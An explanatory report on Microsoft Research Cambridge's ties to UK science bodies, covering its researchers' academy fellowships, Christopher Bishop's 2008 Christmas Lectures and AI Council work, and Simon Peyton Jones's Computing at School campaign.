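# Microsoft Research Cambridge in UK AI Policy, Public Engagement and Science Bodies

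## What is Microsoft Research Cambridge, and how is it tied to Britain's science bodies?

Microsoft Research Cambridge is Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England. It opened in July 1997 as the company's first research laboratory outside the United States. The lab works on machine learning (building software that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand), hardware for data centres and other parts of computer science. Several of its scientists belong to Britain's national academies, and some have lectured on television or sat on committees that advise ministers on AI, mostly in their own names. Separately from the lab and its scientists, Microsoft the corporation has also dealt directly with the British government, notably around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

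### A company lab beside a university

The founding director, Roger Needham, was a computer security pioneer who had run the University of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory for fifteen years. He was still a pro-vice-chancellor, one of the vice-chancellor's deputies, when Microsoft announced the £50 million venture in June 1997. The vice-chancellor, Alec Broers, told Times Higher Education that the company had come to "forge a special relationship" (*Cambridge Gates open*, 1997). Needham expected his recruits to teach at the university and mentor its doctoral students.

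Needham thought the publicity had oversold the lab. About a year later, in The Irish Times' *Microsoft's Cambridge lab still under the microscope*, he described the £50 million as "a metaphorical statement that there's enough money". Three other technology companies had set up research laboratories in Cambridge before Microsoft. Needham's lab had 13 researchers at the time. It had started with three, and by April 2003 it had 75, according to Microsoft (2003).

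The Register (1999), citing the Financial Times, reported that Microsoft had wanted about a fifth of the University of Cambridge's new computer laboratory. The university refused, so Microsoft planned its own building next door.

Needham led the lab until his death in March 2003. Andrew Herbert, a distributed systems specialist and his former doctoral student, took over that April. Andrew Blake, who works on computer vision, was director from 2010 to 2015, followed by Christopher Bishop, a machine learning researcher, from 2015 to 2022. Abigail Sellen, a cognitive psychologist who studies how people use technology, is listed as director in an earlier version of the lab's web page, Microsoft's *Transforming the world through deep research*. The current director is Aditya Nori, who previously led the lab's machine intelligence research, according to his Microsoft profile, *Aditya Nori*.

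In 2003 the lab's fields were programming languages, security, information retrieval, machine learning, computer vision, operating systems and networking. Microsoft now describes a narrower focus centred on AI, covering machine learning for science and industry, hardware for the company's cloud and AI data centres, and the engineering to support both. A recent Microsoft advertisement for a research manager in the lab's Machine Intelligence team lists subjects including memory, reasoning, "agentic behaviour" and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

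### Christopher Bishop

Most of the lab's public history involves Bishop. He trained as a physicist, took a doctorate in quantum field theory at Edinburgh and spent about eight years working on nuclear fusion at Culham, the UK's national fusion laboratory. There he began applying neural networks, a machine learning technique, to fusion data. In the Microsoft interview *60 seconds with … Cambridge Research Lab Director Chris Bishop*, he said his lab was the first to use them for real-time control of a high-temperature fusion plasma. He then changed fields and became a professor at Aston University in Birmingham.

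In July 1997, Bishop was on sabbatical in Cambridge, running a six-month international programme on neural networks, when Microsoft approached him about its new lab, which he joined that year. According to his Microsoft staff profile, *Christopher Bishop*, he became director in 2015 and in 2022 founded AI for Science, a Microsoft research team that applies machine learning to the natural sciences. He also wrote two standard machine learning textbooks, one of them before he joined Microsoft.

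The same profile lists three academy fellowships, which are honours that other scientists vote on, and places on two councils that advised government, the AI Council and the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology. It also lists the 2008 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures.

### How the academies choose their Fellows

The Royal Society is the UK's national academy of science, with founding charters from the 1660s. Its Fellows write FRS after their names. Under the Society's current statutes (2025), two Fellows with personal knowledge of a candidate's scientific contributions must sign a certificate proposing the candidate. Subject committees of Fellows then advise the Society's governing Council on who has the strongest claim. The Council sends up to 85 names a year to the whole Fellowship, and each candidate needs at least two-thirds of the votes cast to be elected.

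The Royal Academy of Engineering does the same job for engineering, and its Fellows put FREng after their names. Nobody can apply to become a Fellow. The Academy's *Election to the Fellowship* explains that two Fellows nominate a candidate and one of 11 specialist panels assesses the case. Two panel members check the facts in each new nomination and seek further opinions. A membership committee then cuts the combined shortlists to no more than 60 candidates, each of whom needs support from more than 85% of the Fellows who vote.

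The Royal Society of Edinburgh, whose Fellows use the letters FRSE, is Scotland's national academy and covers the arts and humanities as well as science. A candidate may approach a Fellow to ask about a nomination, which one Fellow must propose and two must second. According to the society's *Election process*, panels then draw up shortlists and take independent references, the Council settles the final list, and all the Fellows vote.

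A Fellow of the Royal Society mainly gets a vote, the right to nominate other people and stand for the Council, and the use of the building. Fellows pay an annual contribution and sign a promise to work for the good of the Society, which may pay them only for services, expenses, awards or grants. The fellowship belongs to the person, so Fellows keep it when they change jobs, and their employers never gain a seat, a vote or a right to be heard.

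The engineering academy's election criteria, though, give credit for outreach and for "influential personal contributions to prominent committees and agencies" that deal with engineering policy. So a scientist who already sits on public bodies has a somewhat better case for a fellowship, and a fellowship presumably makes further committee invitations more likely. A company that gives its scientists time for such work stands to gain from both the fellowships and the invitations, even if it has no role in either.

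### Bishop's three elections

Bishop was elected a fellow of the engineering academy in 2004, the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 2007 and the Royal Society in 2017, all while he was at the lab. He had also held a chair of computer science at the University of Edinburgh since 1997, and in *Professor Christopher Bishop elected Fellow of the Royal Society of Edinburgh*, the university welcomed the 2007 election as an honour for "our colleague". Both the lab and the university could claim credit for him, which is one reason to be careful about attributing a fellowship to either.

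In Microsoft's announcement, *Chris Bishop elected as a Fellow of the Royal Society*, Bishop said that his 2017 election "reflects the emergence of machine learning as the most transformational technology in computing". He was already helping the Society with public engagement for its machine learning project, so he had some idea of its interests, but this was his interpretation and not the Society's stated reason for electing him. The Society already had an AI researcher among its Fellows. Blake, whose doctorate was in artificial intelligence, had been a Fellow since 2005.

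### The other Fellows

The Royal Society has elected Andrew Blake, Luca Cardelli, Christopher Bishop, Abigail Sellen and the late Sir Tony Hoare as Fellows, according to its website. The Royal Society (2016) named Simon Peyton Jones among that year's 50 new Fellows. Needham was elected in 1985, twelve years before the lab existed.

| Scientist | Elected FRS | Post at the time | At the lab when elected? |
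|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Hoare | 1982 | Professor, University of Oxford | No |
| Roger Needham | 1985 | Professor, University of Cambridge | No |
| Andrew Blake | 2005 | Senior research scientist | Yes |
| Luca Cardelli | 2005 | Assistant director | Yes |
| Simon Peyton Jones | 2016 | Principal researcher | Yes |
| Christopher Bishop | 2017 | Director | Yes |
| Abigail Sellen | 2021 | Deputy director | Yes |

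Blake and Cardelli were among the 44 new Fellows in 2005, when the University of Cambridge listed both as members of the lab. Academia Europaea lists Peyton Jones at the lab from 1998 to 2022 (*Simon Peyton-Jones*) and Hoare at Oxford until he moved to Microsoft in 1999 (*Charles Hoare*).

Five elections in seventeen years is well under 1% of the Royal Society's intake, but it is a lot for a single company site that had 75 researchers in 2003.

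They were elected mostly for technical work. Blake is best known for an algorithm that tracks moving objects in video, and Cardelli for his work on the theory of programming languages. Microsoft said Peyton Jones was elected for his work on functional programming languages, but also for his part in reforming how English schools teach computer science.

Several of these scientists are also Fellows of the Royal Academy of Engineering. The British Machine Vision Association records in *Andrew Blake* that Blake became a Fellow in 1998, the year before he joined Microsoft. Sellen and Hoare are listed as Fellows of the academy on their Royal Society pages.

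### Offices held while at Microsoft

Some people from the lab have held office in Britain's science bodies, which is a closer tie than a fellowship, since a fellow has only one vote among many. Blake sat on the Royal Society's Council, its board of trustees, from December 2010 to November 2012, while he was running the lab. Before that he chaired the committee that advises on candidates in engineering and materials science. His own website, *Professor Andrew Blake AI Consultant*, also lists a 2012 appointment to the board of the EPSRC, the public body that funds university research in engineering and the physical sciences.

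Sellen served on the Royal Society's computer science committee from November 2021 to October 2024, where she helped advise on whom the Society should admit. She also sat on its group on science in the age of AI from July 2023 to May 2024. The Society's statutes require Council members to declare conflicts of interest, and as trustees their duty is to the Society. But a Microsoft employee in these posts had a say in how a national academy was run and whom it admitted.

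In October 2013 the Royal Society also gave Cardelli, a scientist at the lab, one of its Research Professorships, which normally require a full-time university post (Royal Society, 2013). He kept his job at Microsoft and took an honorary position at Oxford, becoming the first industry scientist to hold the award on those terms. Paul Nurse, then the Society's president, defended the arrangement on economic grounds, saying that collaboration between universities and industry fosters innovation.

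Cardelli told Rob Knies, in *Cardelli Named Royal Society Research Professor*, that without a university world in which to exchange and grow ideas, "we would not be able to function as a research organization for industry".

### Two moves into public bodies

Blake was still the lab's director when the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, appointed him as its first director. He left Microsoft in 2015 to take up the post at the institute's headquarters in the British Library. He told Computer Weekly that he liked the idea of "an independent institute with strategic links to commerce and industry". He stepped down in March 2018, according to DataSig, a university research programme, and that year set up an AI laboratory in Cambridge for Samsung. These moves look more like an ordinary career in a field short of senior people than a Microsoft placement.

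More recently, Antony Rowstron moved from Microsoft to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he became Chief Technology Officer. The Org's career profile, *Antony Rowstron*, lists him at Microsoft from May 1999 to June 2025, most recently as a deputy director of Microsoft Research. In *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, the government described ARIA as the UK's "new, independent science funding body", free to fund high-risk research with little bureaucracy. An encyclopaedia article, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, also lists Rowstron among the executives on ARIA's board. His own website refers to his last papers "while at Microsoft Research", which is consistent with his having left Microsoft completely.

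Both men took their knowledge and friendships with them, as anyone would. Microsoft employed neither man in his new job, so in that respect the moves were weaker ties than Blake's years on the Royal Society's Council.

### Merit, or standing for the company?

The academies may have recognised good science and paid little attention to who employed the scientist. The dates support this, since Hoare and Needham had been Fellows for over a decade when Microsoft hired them. Cardelli also did much of the work that the Society credits to him, such as an early compiler and the design of the language Modula-3, in earlier jobs. Candidates must also be approved by subject specialists and then by a large vote, which would be hard for a company to influence.

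The other reading is that Microsoft was acquiring respectability. Bill O'Neill, who edited the Guardian's technology section, made a version of this complaint when the lab was new, asking whether Microsoft was the sort of partner Cambridge wanted. He feared that the deal would "shackle Cambridge staff to the ideals of a ruthless organisation". Needham called this "a misplaced view". He said the lab had its own international researchers and was not employing the university's scientists. He added that almost no European companies were paying for significant computing research, and that the lab let Europeans who wanted to do it stay in Europe.

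Needham's answer on staffing was a little too simple, since he had been one of the university's leaders and expected his researchers to teach there. But the university turned down Microsoft's request for space in its building, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company controlled it.

Both readings are probably right. Microsoft's chief technology officer had told Needham to "Go and get the best people there are", and such people either arrive with honours or tend to receive them later. The company then publicises the honours, as it did for Bishop and Peyton Jones. The Royal Society also had reasons to welcome them. Under its statutes, it aims for a Fellowship that represents excellence in industry as well as universities, and in 2016 it drew attention to the number of new Fellows from business, including Google's Vinton Cerf. Working at Microsoft therefore did not hurt a researcher's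 chances of being honoured and may have helped slightly, but no more than working at a rival would have.

It seems to me that people were elected more for their merit than for their standing, though a company would probably be pleased mainly because of the standing that election brings.

Neither explains what the lab's people did with the offices they held. The Royal Society's committee lists give names, roles and dates, but not what anyone argued in meetings.

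## What did its researchers tell the public and schools about computing and AI?

Christopher Bishop probably reached his largest British audience at Christmas 2008, when he gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures on television. The Royal Institution is a London charity that promotes science to the public, and its lectures for young people date from 1825. In the same year as Bishop's lectures, his colleague Simon Peyton Jones helped start a campaign for English schools to teach computer science. Both men thought schools taught children how to use computers but very little about how computers work.

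### The 2008 Christmas Lectures

The Christmas lecturer speaks in the theatre where Michael Faraday once lectured, and children from the audience help with the experiments. Bishop told Knies in *Cambridge Researcher's Special Christmas Gift* that a committee shortlists four or five scientists and gives each a screen test. For his, Bishop used Faraday's notes on silver sulphide, the first known semiconductor, which Faraday had discovered in the same building in 1833. A Cambridge glass-blower copied the original apparatus, and a member of the Royal Institution's staff played a child volunteer.

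Microsoft released Bishop from some of his duties for several months, and its research arm sponsored the lectures, according to Microsoft's *Royal Institute Christmas Lectures*, a blog post by an employee. The company sponsored them again in 2010, when the lecturer was Mark Miodownik, a materials scientist from outside Microsoft (Rob, 2010, *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures sponsored by Microsoft Research*), so the sponsorship was not just a way to promote its own employee. Still, in 2008 a software company helped pay for television about computing presented by its own employee, and neither Bishop's interview nor the blog post mentions whether the money or the choice of lecturer came first.

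Windfall Films produced the 2008 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures as five 45-minute programmes for Channel Five, according to its *RI Christmas Lectures 2008* (2008). The University of Oxford's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures 2008 and OUCL Strachey Lecture in Computer Science* (2008) lists the broadcasts at 7.15pm from 29 December 2008 to 2 January 2009. When the Royal Institution signed with Five in 2005, Times Higher Education reported that scientists were disdainful of a broadcaster associated with football and soft porn. A reply in the same publication, evidently from the Royal Institution, promised that a peak-time slot would bring in many more viewers.

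It is unclear how many people watched the 2008 series. Bishop expected to be "presenting in front of a million people", but neither the Royal Institution nor Windfall Films gives a viewing figure on its page for the series. The Royal Institution planned to send a DVD to every secondary school in the UK.

Bishop (2008) began *Hi-tech trek* with the microprocessor. A chip the size of a fingernail then held about 400 million components and cost as much as a second-hand bicycle. He explained how factories make such chips and why engineers were struggling to keep making them faster, then finished with more speculative ideas such as computers based on DNA.

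In the second lecture, Bishop discussed computers that people do not notice. Desktops and laptops made up fewer than 1% of the computers manufactured each year, and the rest went into things like phones, toys and cars. Few of those have a keyboard, so he demonstrated touch screens, three-dimensional displays and screens that roll up. He told Knies that these small computers share information and make decisions, "often without us even being aware of it". This was a good forecast, but he presented it as a marvel and did not dwell on privacy in the interview.

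The third lecture, on software, covered binary arithmetic and how a hard disk stores information. Bishop also wanted children to know that computers have limits. Some practical problems are so hard that the most powerful supercomputer would need trillions of years to solve them. He spent the last ten minutes on quantum computers, which might get round some of those limits.

In the fourth lecture, on the internet, Bishop asked why it is safe to send a credit card number through hundreds of strangers' computers. The answer depends on the discovery that two people can agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send, which he considered one of the most remarkable discoveries in computer science. In one standard method, each person picks a private number, combines it with a number that everyone knows, and sends the result to the other. Each then combines their own private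 number with the result they received, and both arrive at the same secret. Combining the numbers is quick, but undoing it is extremely slow, so an eavesdropper who has only the two results cannot practically work out the secret.

The series had about 100 demonstrations, and Bishop believed quite a few were new. He wanted to explain an abstract subject with physical things, such as beakers of coloured water, rubber bands and string.

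### How the fifth lecture explained AI

The last lecture, "Digital intelligence", was the closest to Bishop's own research. He spent most of it on one task, recognising everyday objects. *Even the most sophisticated computers can't tell a dog from a cat* (Bishop, 2009), an extract published in The Independent, gives the main reasons this is difficult for computers. Cats and dogs vary in size, colour and shape, and photographs of them vary in lighting and background. Even working out which part of the picture is the animal is hard for a computer.

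In the 1970s, researchers tried to solve such problems with expert systems, which are programs built from handwritten rules. But a rule about fur length fails for a long-haired cat or a short-haired dog. The alternative was machine learning, and the Royal Institution's page on Bishop's lecture *Hi-tech trek* lists handwriting recognition as one of machine learning's successes.

Reading handwritten digits is a good example of how a program learns. People collect thousands of scanned digits and label each one with the right answer, rather than telling the computer what a 7 looks like. To the computer, a scan is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each dot. In a simple version, the program multiplies those numbers by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the results to get a score for each digit from 0 to 9. It then guesses the digit with the highest score.

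The first guesses are no better than chance. After each mistake, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to raise the right digit's score and lower the wrong one's. After many rounds, the program gets most of its examples right. The programmers then test it on digits it has never seen, because a program that had only memorised its examples would do badly on new ones. If enough of the 7s in the examples have a bar through them, the weights adjust to allow for it, although no programmer has written a rule about it.

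Bishop, then the lab's deputy director, had used handwriting as an example in a science festival talk that March. *Machine learning and clever 8-year olds*, a report in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, recorded his point that people read messy writing easily while computers have to learn to do it.

The publicity for the lectures focused on comparing computers with small children. Times Higher Education asked why a three-year-old is better at recognising everyday objects than the world's most powerful supercomputer, and the University of Oxford's notice said that a three-year-old could also beat a supercomputer at a jigsaw.

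This was a fair claim about vision in 2008, but it was out of date within a few years. In 2012 a neural network trained on more than a million labelled photographs won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Telling cats from dogs soon became a student exercise, though those networks needed to see far more cats than a toddler does. Computers also became good at speech and translation, which the lecture's billing had listed as hard for them. The jigsaw involves two skills. Computers are well suited to working out which pieces match, but children have kept their advantage over robots for longer in picking the pieces up and pressing them into place.

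Bishop's central idea has held up well, since today's AI systems do learn from examples. He was less successful at predicting which kind of learning would prevail. In *Third Generation Machine Intelligence*, a lecture at Oxford in February 2009, he treated handwritten rules as the first generation of AI, neural networks as the second, and a newer approach as the third. Two years later, in The Engineer's *Machine learning expert Prof Chris Bishop*, he described Infer.NET, his group's software for building programs that reason with probabilities, as "our big thing for the next five to 10 years". Neural networks then came to dominate the field. But he was right when he told the magazine that fast, cheap computers and much more data would make the coming decade a golden age for machine learning.

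### Two other lecturers on intelligent machines

In *2008 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures*, Crick (2013) called Bishop's series "the single instance" of a computer scientist giving the Christmas Lectures. Bishop made a narrower claim, telling Knies that it was the first series on computer science.

Bishop's version looks correct. The Royal Institution's *The origin of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES* lists past series back to the 1960s, including ones on radio, measurement and the home of the future, but none on computing as a subject. An earlier series on computing is unlikely, since universities only began to set up computer science departments in the early 1960s, according to *Learning to Compute* (Wohl, 2025), a history of computing in English schools.

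Crick's version is doubtful because Kevin Warwick gave the 2000 lectures, "Rise of the robots", one of which was titled "Things that think". According to Times Higher Education, Warwick was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading and had a first degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in computing. Bishop's degrees were both in physics. Judged by their doctorates, Warwick was a computer scientist and Bishop was not. Crick is right only if the test is the title of a lecturer's professorship.

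Warwick also gave children a very different idea of AI. Windfall Films' *RI Christmas Lectures 2000* (2000) described a series about who would be best suited to the future if robots were better, faster and stronger than people. Writing for the committee of Britain's largest society of AI researchers, Colton (2000) complained in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* that Warwick's opinions were far from those of most researchers and that giving him the lectures was "a danger to the public perception of science". The Royal Institution's director of operations said in Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000) that it had received 28 complaints, some of them suspiciously alike, and defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator.

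Bishop's example of a supercomputer losing to a toddler was probably much closer to what the society wanted children to hear. Colton had written that AI researchers were avoiding long-term predictions and working on particular tasks, and most of Bishop's lecture was about one such task.

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave the next series on AI in 2023. By then the theatre audience could play Alan Turing's imitation game, judging whether a human or a machine was answering their questions. Wooldridge also explained how large language models such as ChatGPT work, according to the University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* (2023). Much of his last lecture was about the harms of AI. The Royal Institution (2023) lists biased systems, fake news, deepfakes and the possibility of AI in charge of weapons starting a war by accident.

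The Royal Institution's summary of Bishop's AI lecture mentions no dangers. The lecture's date probably explains this better than his employer does, because software at the time could not tell a cat from a dog, and few people were frightened of it. Companies were also involved in 2023, when the IT firm CGI supported the lectures and researchers from Google's AI company DeepMind appeared in one of them.

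Wooldridge's series drew 1.6 million viewers on television and iPlayer in its first month, making it BBC Four's second most watched factual programme of the year, according to the Royal Institution's *Impact report 2023-24* (2024).

### Bishop's later talks and his 2019 warning

The Christmas Lectures led to more public work. In 2009, Bishop appeared with that year's lecturer, Sue Hartley, at an event advertised in The Lecture List's *Great ideas behind the digital revolution* (2009). In 2010, he gave the Turing Lecture, an annual talk run by two British professional societies for computing and engineering. He also became a vice-president of the Royal Institution that year. In 2011, the Royal Academy of Engineering awarded him its Rooke Medal for promoting engineering to the public, according to The Engineer.

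AI was still only part of his message. *Big Ideas in Computer Science* (Naughton, 2012) lists the five great ideas in computer science he chose at the Cambridge Science Festival in March 2012: photolithography (the printing process behind microchips), algorithms, cryptography, machine learning and biology as computation. Machine learning was one of the five, the same share as in 2008.

By October 2019 he was director of the lab and AI was the main subject. That month he spoke at Future Decoded, Microsoft's largest UK event, to an audience that included journalists and business leaders. According to Microsoft, he said there was "another big risk with AI" that people seldom discussed, which was that they might turn away from the technology if they concentrated too much on its dangers. He argued that failing to collect and use data would "literally cost lives", and that in many cases it might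 even be unethical not to use AI.

Bishop's example was John Snow, the doctor who mapped London's cholera cases in the 1850s and traced an outbreak to a water pump. Snow had the pump's handle removed, and cases in the area fell. Bishop then mentioned Microsoft's new partnership with the drug company Novartis.

Bishop's argument is partly right. Delay can kill people too, and their deaths are easy to overlook because nobody knows which patients would have lived if a treatment had come sooner. But Microsoft sells AI, so it gains from faster adoption whether or not any lives are saved, and Bishop was speaking for the company at its own event about a deal it had just made. That does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, and his example provides little. Taking the handle off a pump is easy to do and easy to reverse, while a faulty medical system could harm many patients before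 anyone noticed. His argument also needs an estimate of the deaths such a system might cause.

Bishop added that the work had to be "grounded in trust". His concern about pessimism was not unique to Microsoft, since the AI Council, on which he served, also wanted to change public perceptions of AI.

### Computing at School

Peyton Jones had more effect on what children learn. In 2008 he and three others started Computing at School, a group that wanted computer science to become a proper school subject. *Computing at school in the UK* (Peyton Jones, Mitchell and Humphreys, 2013) says the group began at a meeting in the lab. Peyton Jones later told Cambridge Network that "we didn't think our chances of success were very good".

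English schools were then teaching information and communication technology, or ICT, which mostly meant using software. The BBC's *A computing revolution in schools* said ICT had a reputation as an undemanding course in "office - or rather Microsoft Office - skills". A Microsoft scientist was therefore campaigning against lessons that trained children to use Microsoft's products, which suggests the campaign was not simply marketing.

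Peyton Jones and two colleagues argued that computer science is a discipline like mathematics or chemistry, with ideas that last for decades and do not depend on any particular machine. They wanted every child to learn some of it from primary school, just as every child learns some physics although very few become physicists. They also warned politicians against treating programming as the whole subject. They compared programming to laboratory work, which physics needs but which no school would offer without also teaching physics. Technology companies wanted more graduates who could program, and the three used that argument too, but found that it convinced people more than it inspired them.

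The group grew from four people to 3,700 by April 2013, about two-thirds of them schoolteachers. Volunteers ran its 57 local branches. It also partnered with the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, which gave it money and official standing.

In February 2011, *Next Gen*, a report produced largely by the video games and visual effects industries, called for computer science in the national curriculum. In August, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in a lecture in Edinburgh that he was "flabbergasted" to find that British schools did not teach it as standard, and within weeks the Prime Minister said that Schmidt was right. In January 2012, the Royal Society's report *Shut down or restart?* found the teaching of computing "highly unsatisfactory" and attributed this partly to a shortage of teachers who could go beyond the basics. That month, the education secretary,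 Michael Gove, promised to reform the subject. England's new computing curriculum began in September 2014.

Microsoft's *Computing at School Rethinking How Computing Is Taught* said the government had "taken the advice of a group of computer scientists and teachers" and named Peyton Jones as one of the group's leaders. Microsoft's *From ICT to Computing* (2014) called him the driving force behind "our campaign". Peyton Jones and colleagues, however, described Computing at School as a group of individuals, not companies.

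The evidence for the group's influence goes beyond the company's word. Peyton Jones and colleagues, who were insiders, say that the group's activity and writings partly inspired the Royal Society's report. Wohl, an outsider, also treats the group's work and the two reports as instrumental in the change. The group had been calling for a "rigorous" subject discipline, and Gove used the same word in his speech, calling computer science "a rigorous, fascinating and intellectually challenging subject". When the government needed a detailed curriculum, the British Computer Society, the group's partner, led the consultation on it with the Royal Academy of Engineering.

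But others influenced the timing at least as much. Wohl identifies Schmidt's speech as the catalyst, and the BBC gives most of the credit to *Next Gen* and to discontented teachers and computing professionals. The campaigners reacted to Gove's speech with "astonishment and delight", so they are very unlikely to have arranged it. Most likely, Computing at School supplied many of the ideas, while Google and the games industry got ministers to act on them.

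Microsoft itself was also involved. Wohl names it among the organisations that gave Gove their views, and says it commissioned the Royal Society's report with Google and university computer science departments, although Peyton Jones and colleagues say that Steve Furber, who helped design the BBC Micro, a popular school computer of the 1980s, led the decision to do the work. Because the company and its scientist mostly agreed on this subject, it is difficult to separate their aims.

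The reform went further than many campaigners had asked. Wohl writes that most of them had wanted to add computer science to the existing ICT skills, while Gove wanted to replace those skills. Some ICT teachers told the BBC that the government had been too hasty and had lowered the subject's status even further.

In March 2019 Peyton Jones, still a researcher at Microsoft, became the first chair of the National Centre for Computing Education. The £84 million body was set up to improve the teaching of the new subject of computing across England, according to Tes' *Computing teachers' leader to chair National Centre for Computing Education* (2019).

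## What part did the lab play in advising the UK government on AI?

In May 2019, the government appointed Christopher Bishop to its new AI Council. By March 2020 he was also attending the Council for Science and Technology, whose outside experts advise the Prime Minister on science and technology across government. Bishop directed the lab for most of his time on both councils, but he served as an individual and the lab had no seat on either.

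### The AI Council

The AI Council was an independent expert committee that advised the government on AI from 2019 to 2023. The idea came from a 2017 government review of AI. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, co-wrote the review and also joined the Council.

The UK government's press release of 16 May 2019, *Leading experts appointed to AI Council to supercharge the UK's artificial intelligence*, lists 21 members besides the chair, the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. Bishop was one of several from business. Members also came from universities, the BBC, the NHS, Mastercard, the online grocer Ocado and AI start-ups. Microsoft had no obvious advantage over its main rivals, because the council also included Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind and Neil Lawrence, a director of machine learning at Amazon and a professor at Sheffield.

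According to the UK government's *AI Council*, the Council focused on three main areas. One was public understanding of AI, including "tackling negative perceptions", to give businesses and the public more confidence in it. The others were AI skills, including the diversity of people working in the field, and safe, fair and legal ways to share data.

The first of these was partly promotion, since ministers had set up the Council partly to encourage the use of AI. But at the first meeting, in September 2019, members also wanted people to understand what AI could not yet do, according to the AI Council's minutes. A month later, Bishop warned against dwelling too much on AI's dangers, which fitted this part of the Council's work. He had missed the meeting, but he may still have influenced the Council's themes, because they came from individual conversations with members over the summer.

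Under the AI Council's terms of reference, members sat "in a personal and voluntary capacity, not representing their organisation". They served for up to three years at a time and gave about two days a quarter. They could not use the Council to promote the interests of firms they were connected with. They also could not send deputies, so nobody else from Microsoft could take Bishop's place.

In practice, Bishop was publicly identified with Microsoft. The minutes put "Microsoft Research Lab" next to his name, and the company publicised the appointment in *Chris Bishop appointed to UK’s AI Council*. But Microsoft does not seem to have been entitled to a seat. The government's last list of members includes nobody from the company, while DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim joined in 2021, after Suleyman had left.

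### The Roadmap and the National AI Strategy

The Council's most important work was its AI Roadmap, which called for a national AI strategy. In March 2020, members told two ministers that AI needed a strong government vision, with funding and agreement between departments, according to the AI Council's minutes for that month. At a meeting in June, they discussed the government's research strategy, a House of Commons inquiry and the economic recovery from Covid-19, and each time concluded that the Council needed its own vision and a "Roadmap" for achieving it. Members agreed to work on both papers between meetings, according to the minutes for the June meeting.

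In September 2020 they split into small groups to discuss how to give the Roadmap "the desired impact", and the AI Council's minutes for that month mention concentrating on subjects that had less government support. In December, Goldstaub reported that the work had involved more than 50 meetings with people in the AI community. The Roadmap was not yet out, but the December minutes describe it as "already influencing Government policy making".

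Hall said that the Council presented the Roadmap in January 2021, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Discussion Event Record Note* (2022). By the Council's meeting on 11 March, the government had committed to publishing a National AI Strategy that year. The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, told members that they would play "a leading role in informing" the strategy, according to the AI Council's minutes of the meeting.

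The Council then held round tables and, with the Alan Turing Institute, ran an online survey that drew over 400 responses. Shortly before the strategy came out in September 2021, an official from the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, thanked members for their "central role in gathering evidence". The Council's minutes for 9 September 2021 give both the Roadmap and the survey as sources of recommendations and findings.

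Under the strategy, the government would invest in what AI developers needed, such as skilled people, data and computing power. It would also spread the use of AI across the economy and regulate AI in a way that favoured innovation while protecting the public.

The Roadmap very probably had some effect, though ministers may also have wanted a national strategy for their own reasons. The Council asked for a strategy and got one within nine months, and officials credited its work before publication. However, officials usually thank volunteers generously, and gathering evidence is a smaller job than deciding policy. The Office for AI developed the strategy and asked Council members to comment on its themes.

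The Council also worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, to publish a report on the legal side of data sharing. The Council gave the government its views on defence, screening company takeovers for national security risks, and how public bodies should disclose their use of algorithms.

### How often did Bishop attend?

Bishop is listed in eleven sets of AI Council minutes. He attended three of the meetings, on 11 June 2020, 17 September 2020 and 18 May 2021, and sent apologies for the other eight. The Council expected members to attend most meetings and at least two a year. According to these minutes, he attended two only in 2020.

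The count may be incomplete, because the AI Council was supposed to meet every quarter but its minutes have a gap between September 2021 and April 2022. The April 2022 minutes also mention an informal meeting earlier that month.

Of the members named in all eleven sets of minutes, only Sir Adrian Smith, head of the Alan Turing Institute, attended as few meetings as Bishop, with three each. Hall, Rachel Dunscombe of the NHS Digital Academy and Paul Clarke, who was at Ocado until late 2020, attended all eleven. Smith's institute nevertheless ran the survey with the Council, so an organisation could do much of the work even if its member missed most meetings. There is no similar sign of a contribution from the lab.

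The three meetings Bishop attended gave him a chance to influence the AI Council's most important work. At the first, members decided to write the Roadmap, and at the second they discussed how to make it effective. At the third, they responded to the emerging themes of the National AI Strategy, according to the Council's minutes for 18 May 2021.

He missed the discussions in which Microsoft had the most obvious commercial interest. In September 2021 members gave their first views on how copyright law should treat the use of protected works in machine learning. In April and September 2022 they discussed how the government should regulate AI. Ibrahim of DeepMind attended all three meetings.

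The AI Council's advice on regulation probably suited Microsoft, since technology companies generally prefer light regulation. In April 2022, members told officials that the government should stay flexible and encourage innovation. In September, they again supported the government's approach, which was to rely on existing regulators and avoid new legislation for the time being. Members with no connection to technology companies supported this approach too. The council's September minutes also record members' concern that regulators should have adequate powers and expertise.

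This evidence does not show what Bishop argued. The Council's published summaries attributed remarks to individuals only where it had to record a conflict of interest, and the minutes of his three meetings mention no conflicts. Members also did much of their work outside meetings, so he could have helped with a draft without attending the next meeting. A member who attended every meeting might also have said very little.

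The AI Council's working groups show more clearly who took on extra work. Lawrence and Martin Tisné, of the philanthropic organisation Luminate, led the data group, and Hall led the skills group. The Council had not yet chosen a leader for the third group, on how people talk about AI. At an informal meeting that December, which Bishop also missed, the Council's members planned to map existing stories about AI and find out who was telling them, according to the AI Council's December 2019 minutes.

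### The Prime Minister's council

The CST was set up in 1993, before the AI Council, and covers much more. It reports directly to the Prime Minister. The UK government said in *New Co-Chair of the Prime Minister’s Council for Science and Technology* (April 2021) that the CST's advice contributed to the creation of the Alan Turing Institute, which Andrew Blake left the lab to run. The government's chief scientific adviser co-chairs the council with someone from outside government. Most members are academics and business leaders, and the heads of the national academies are automatically members.

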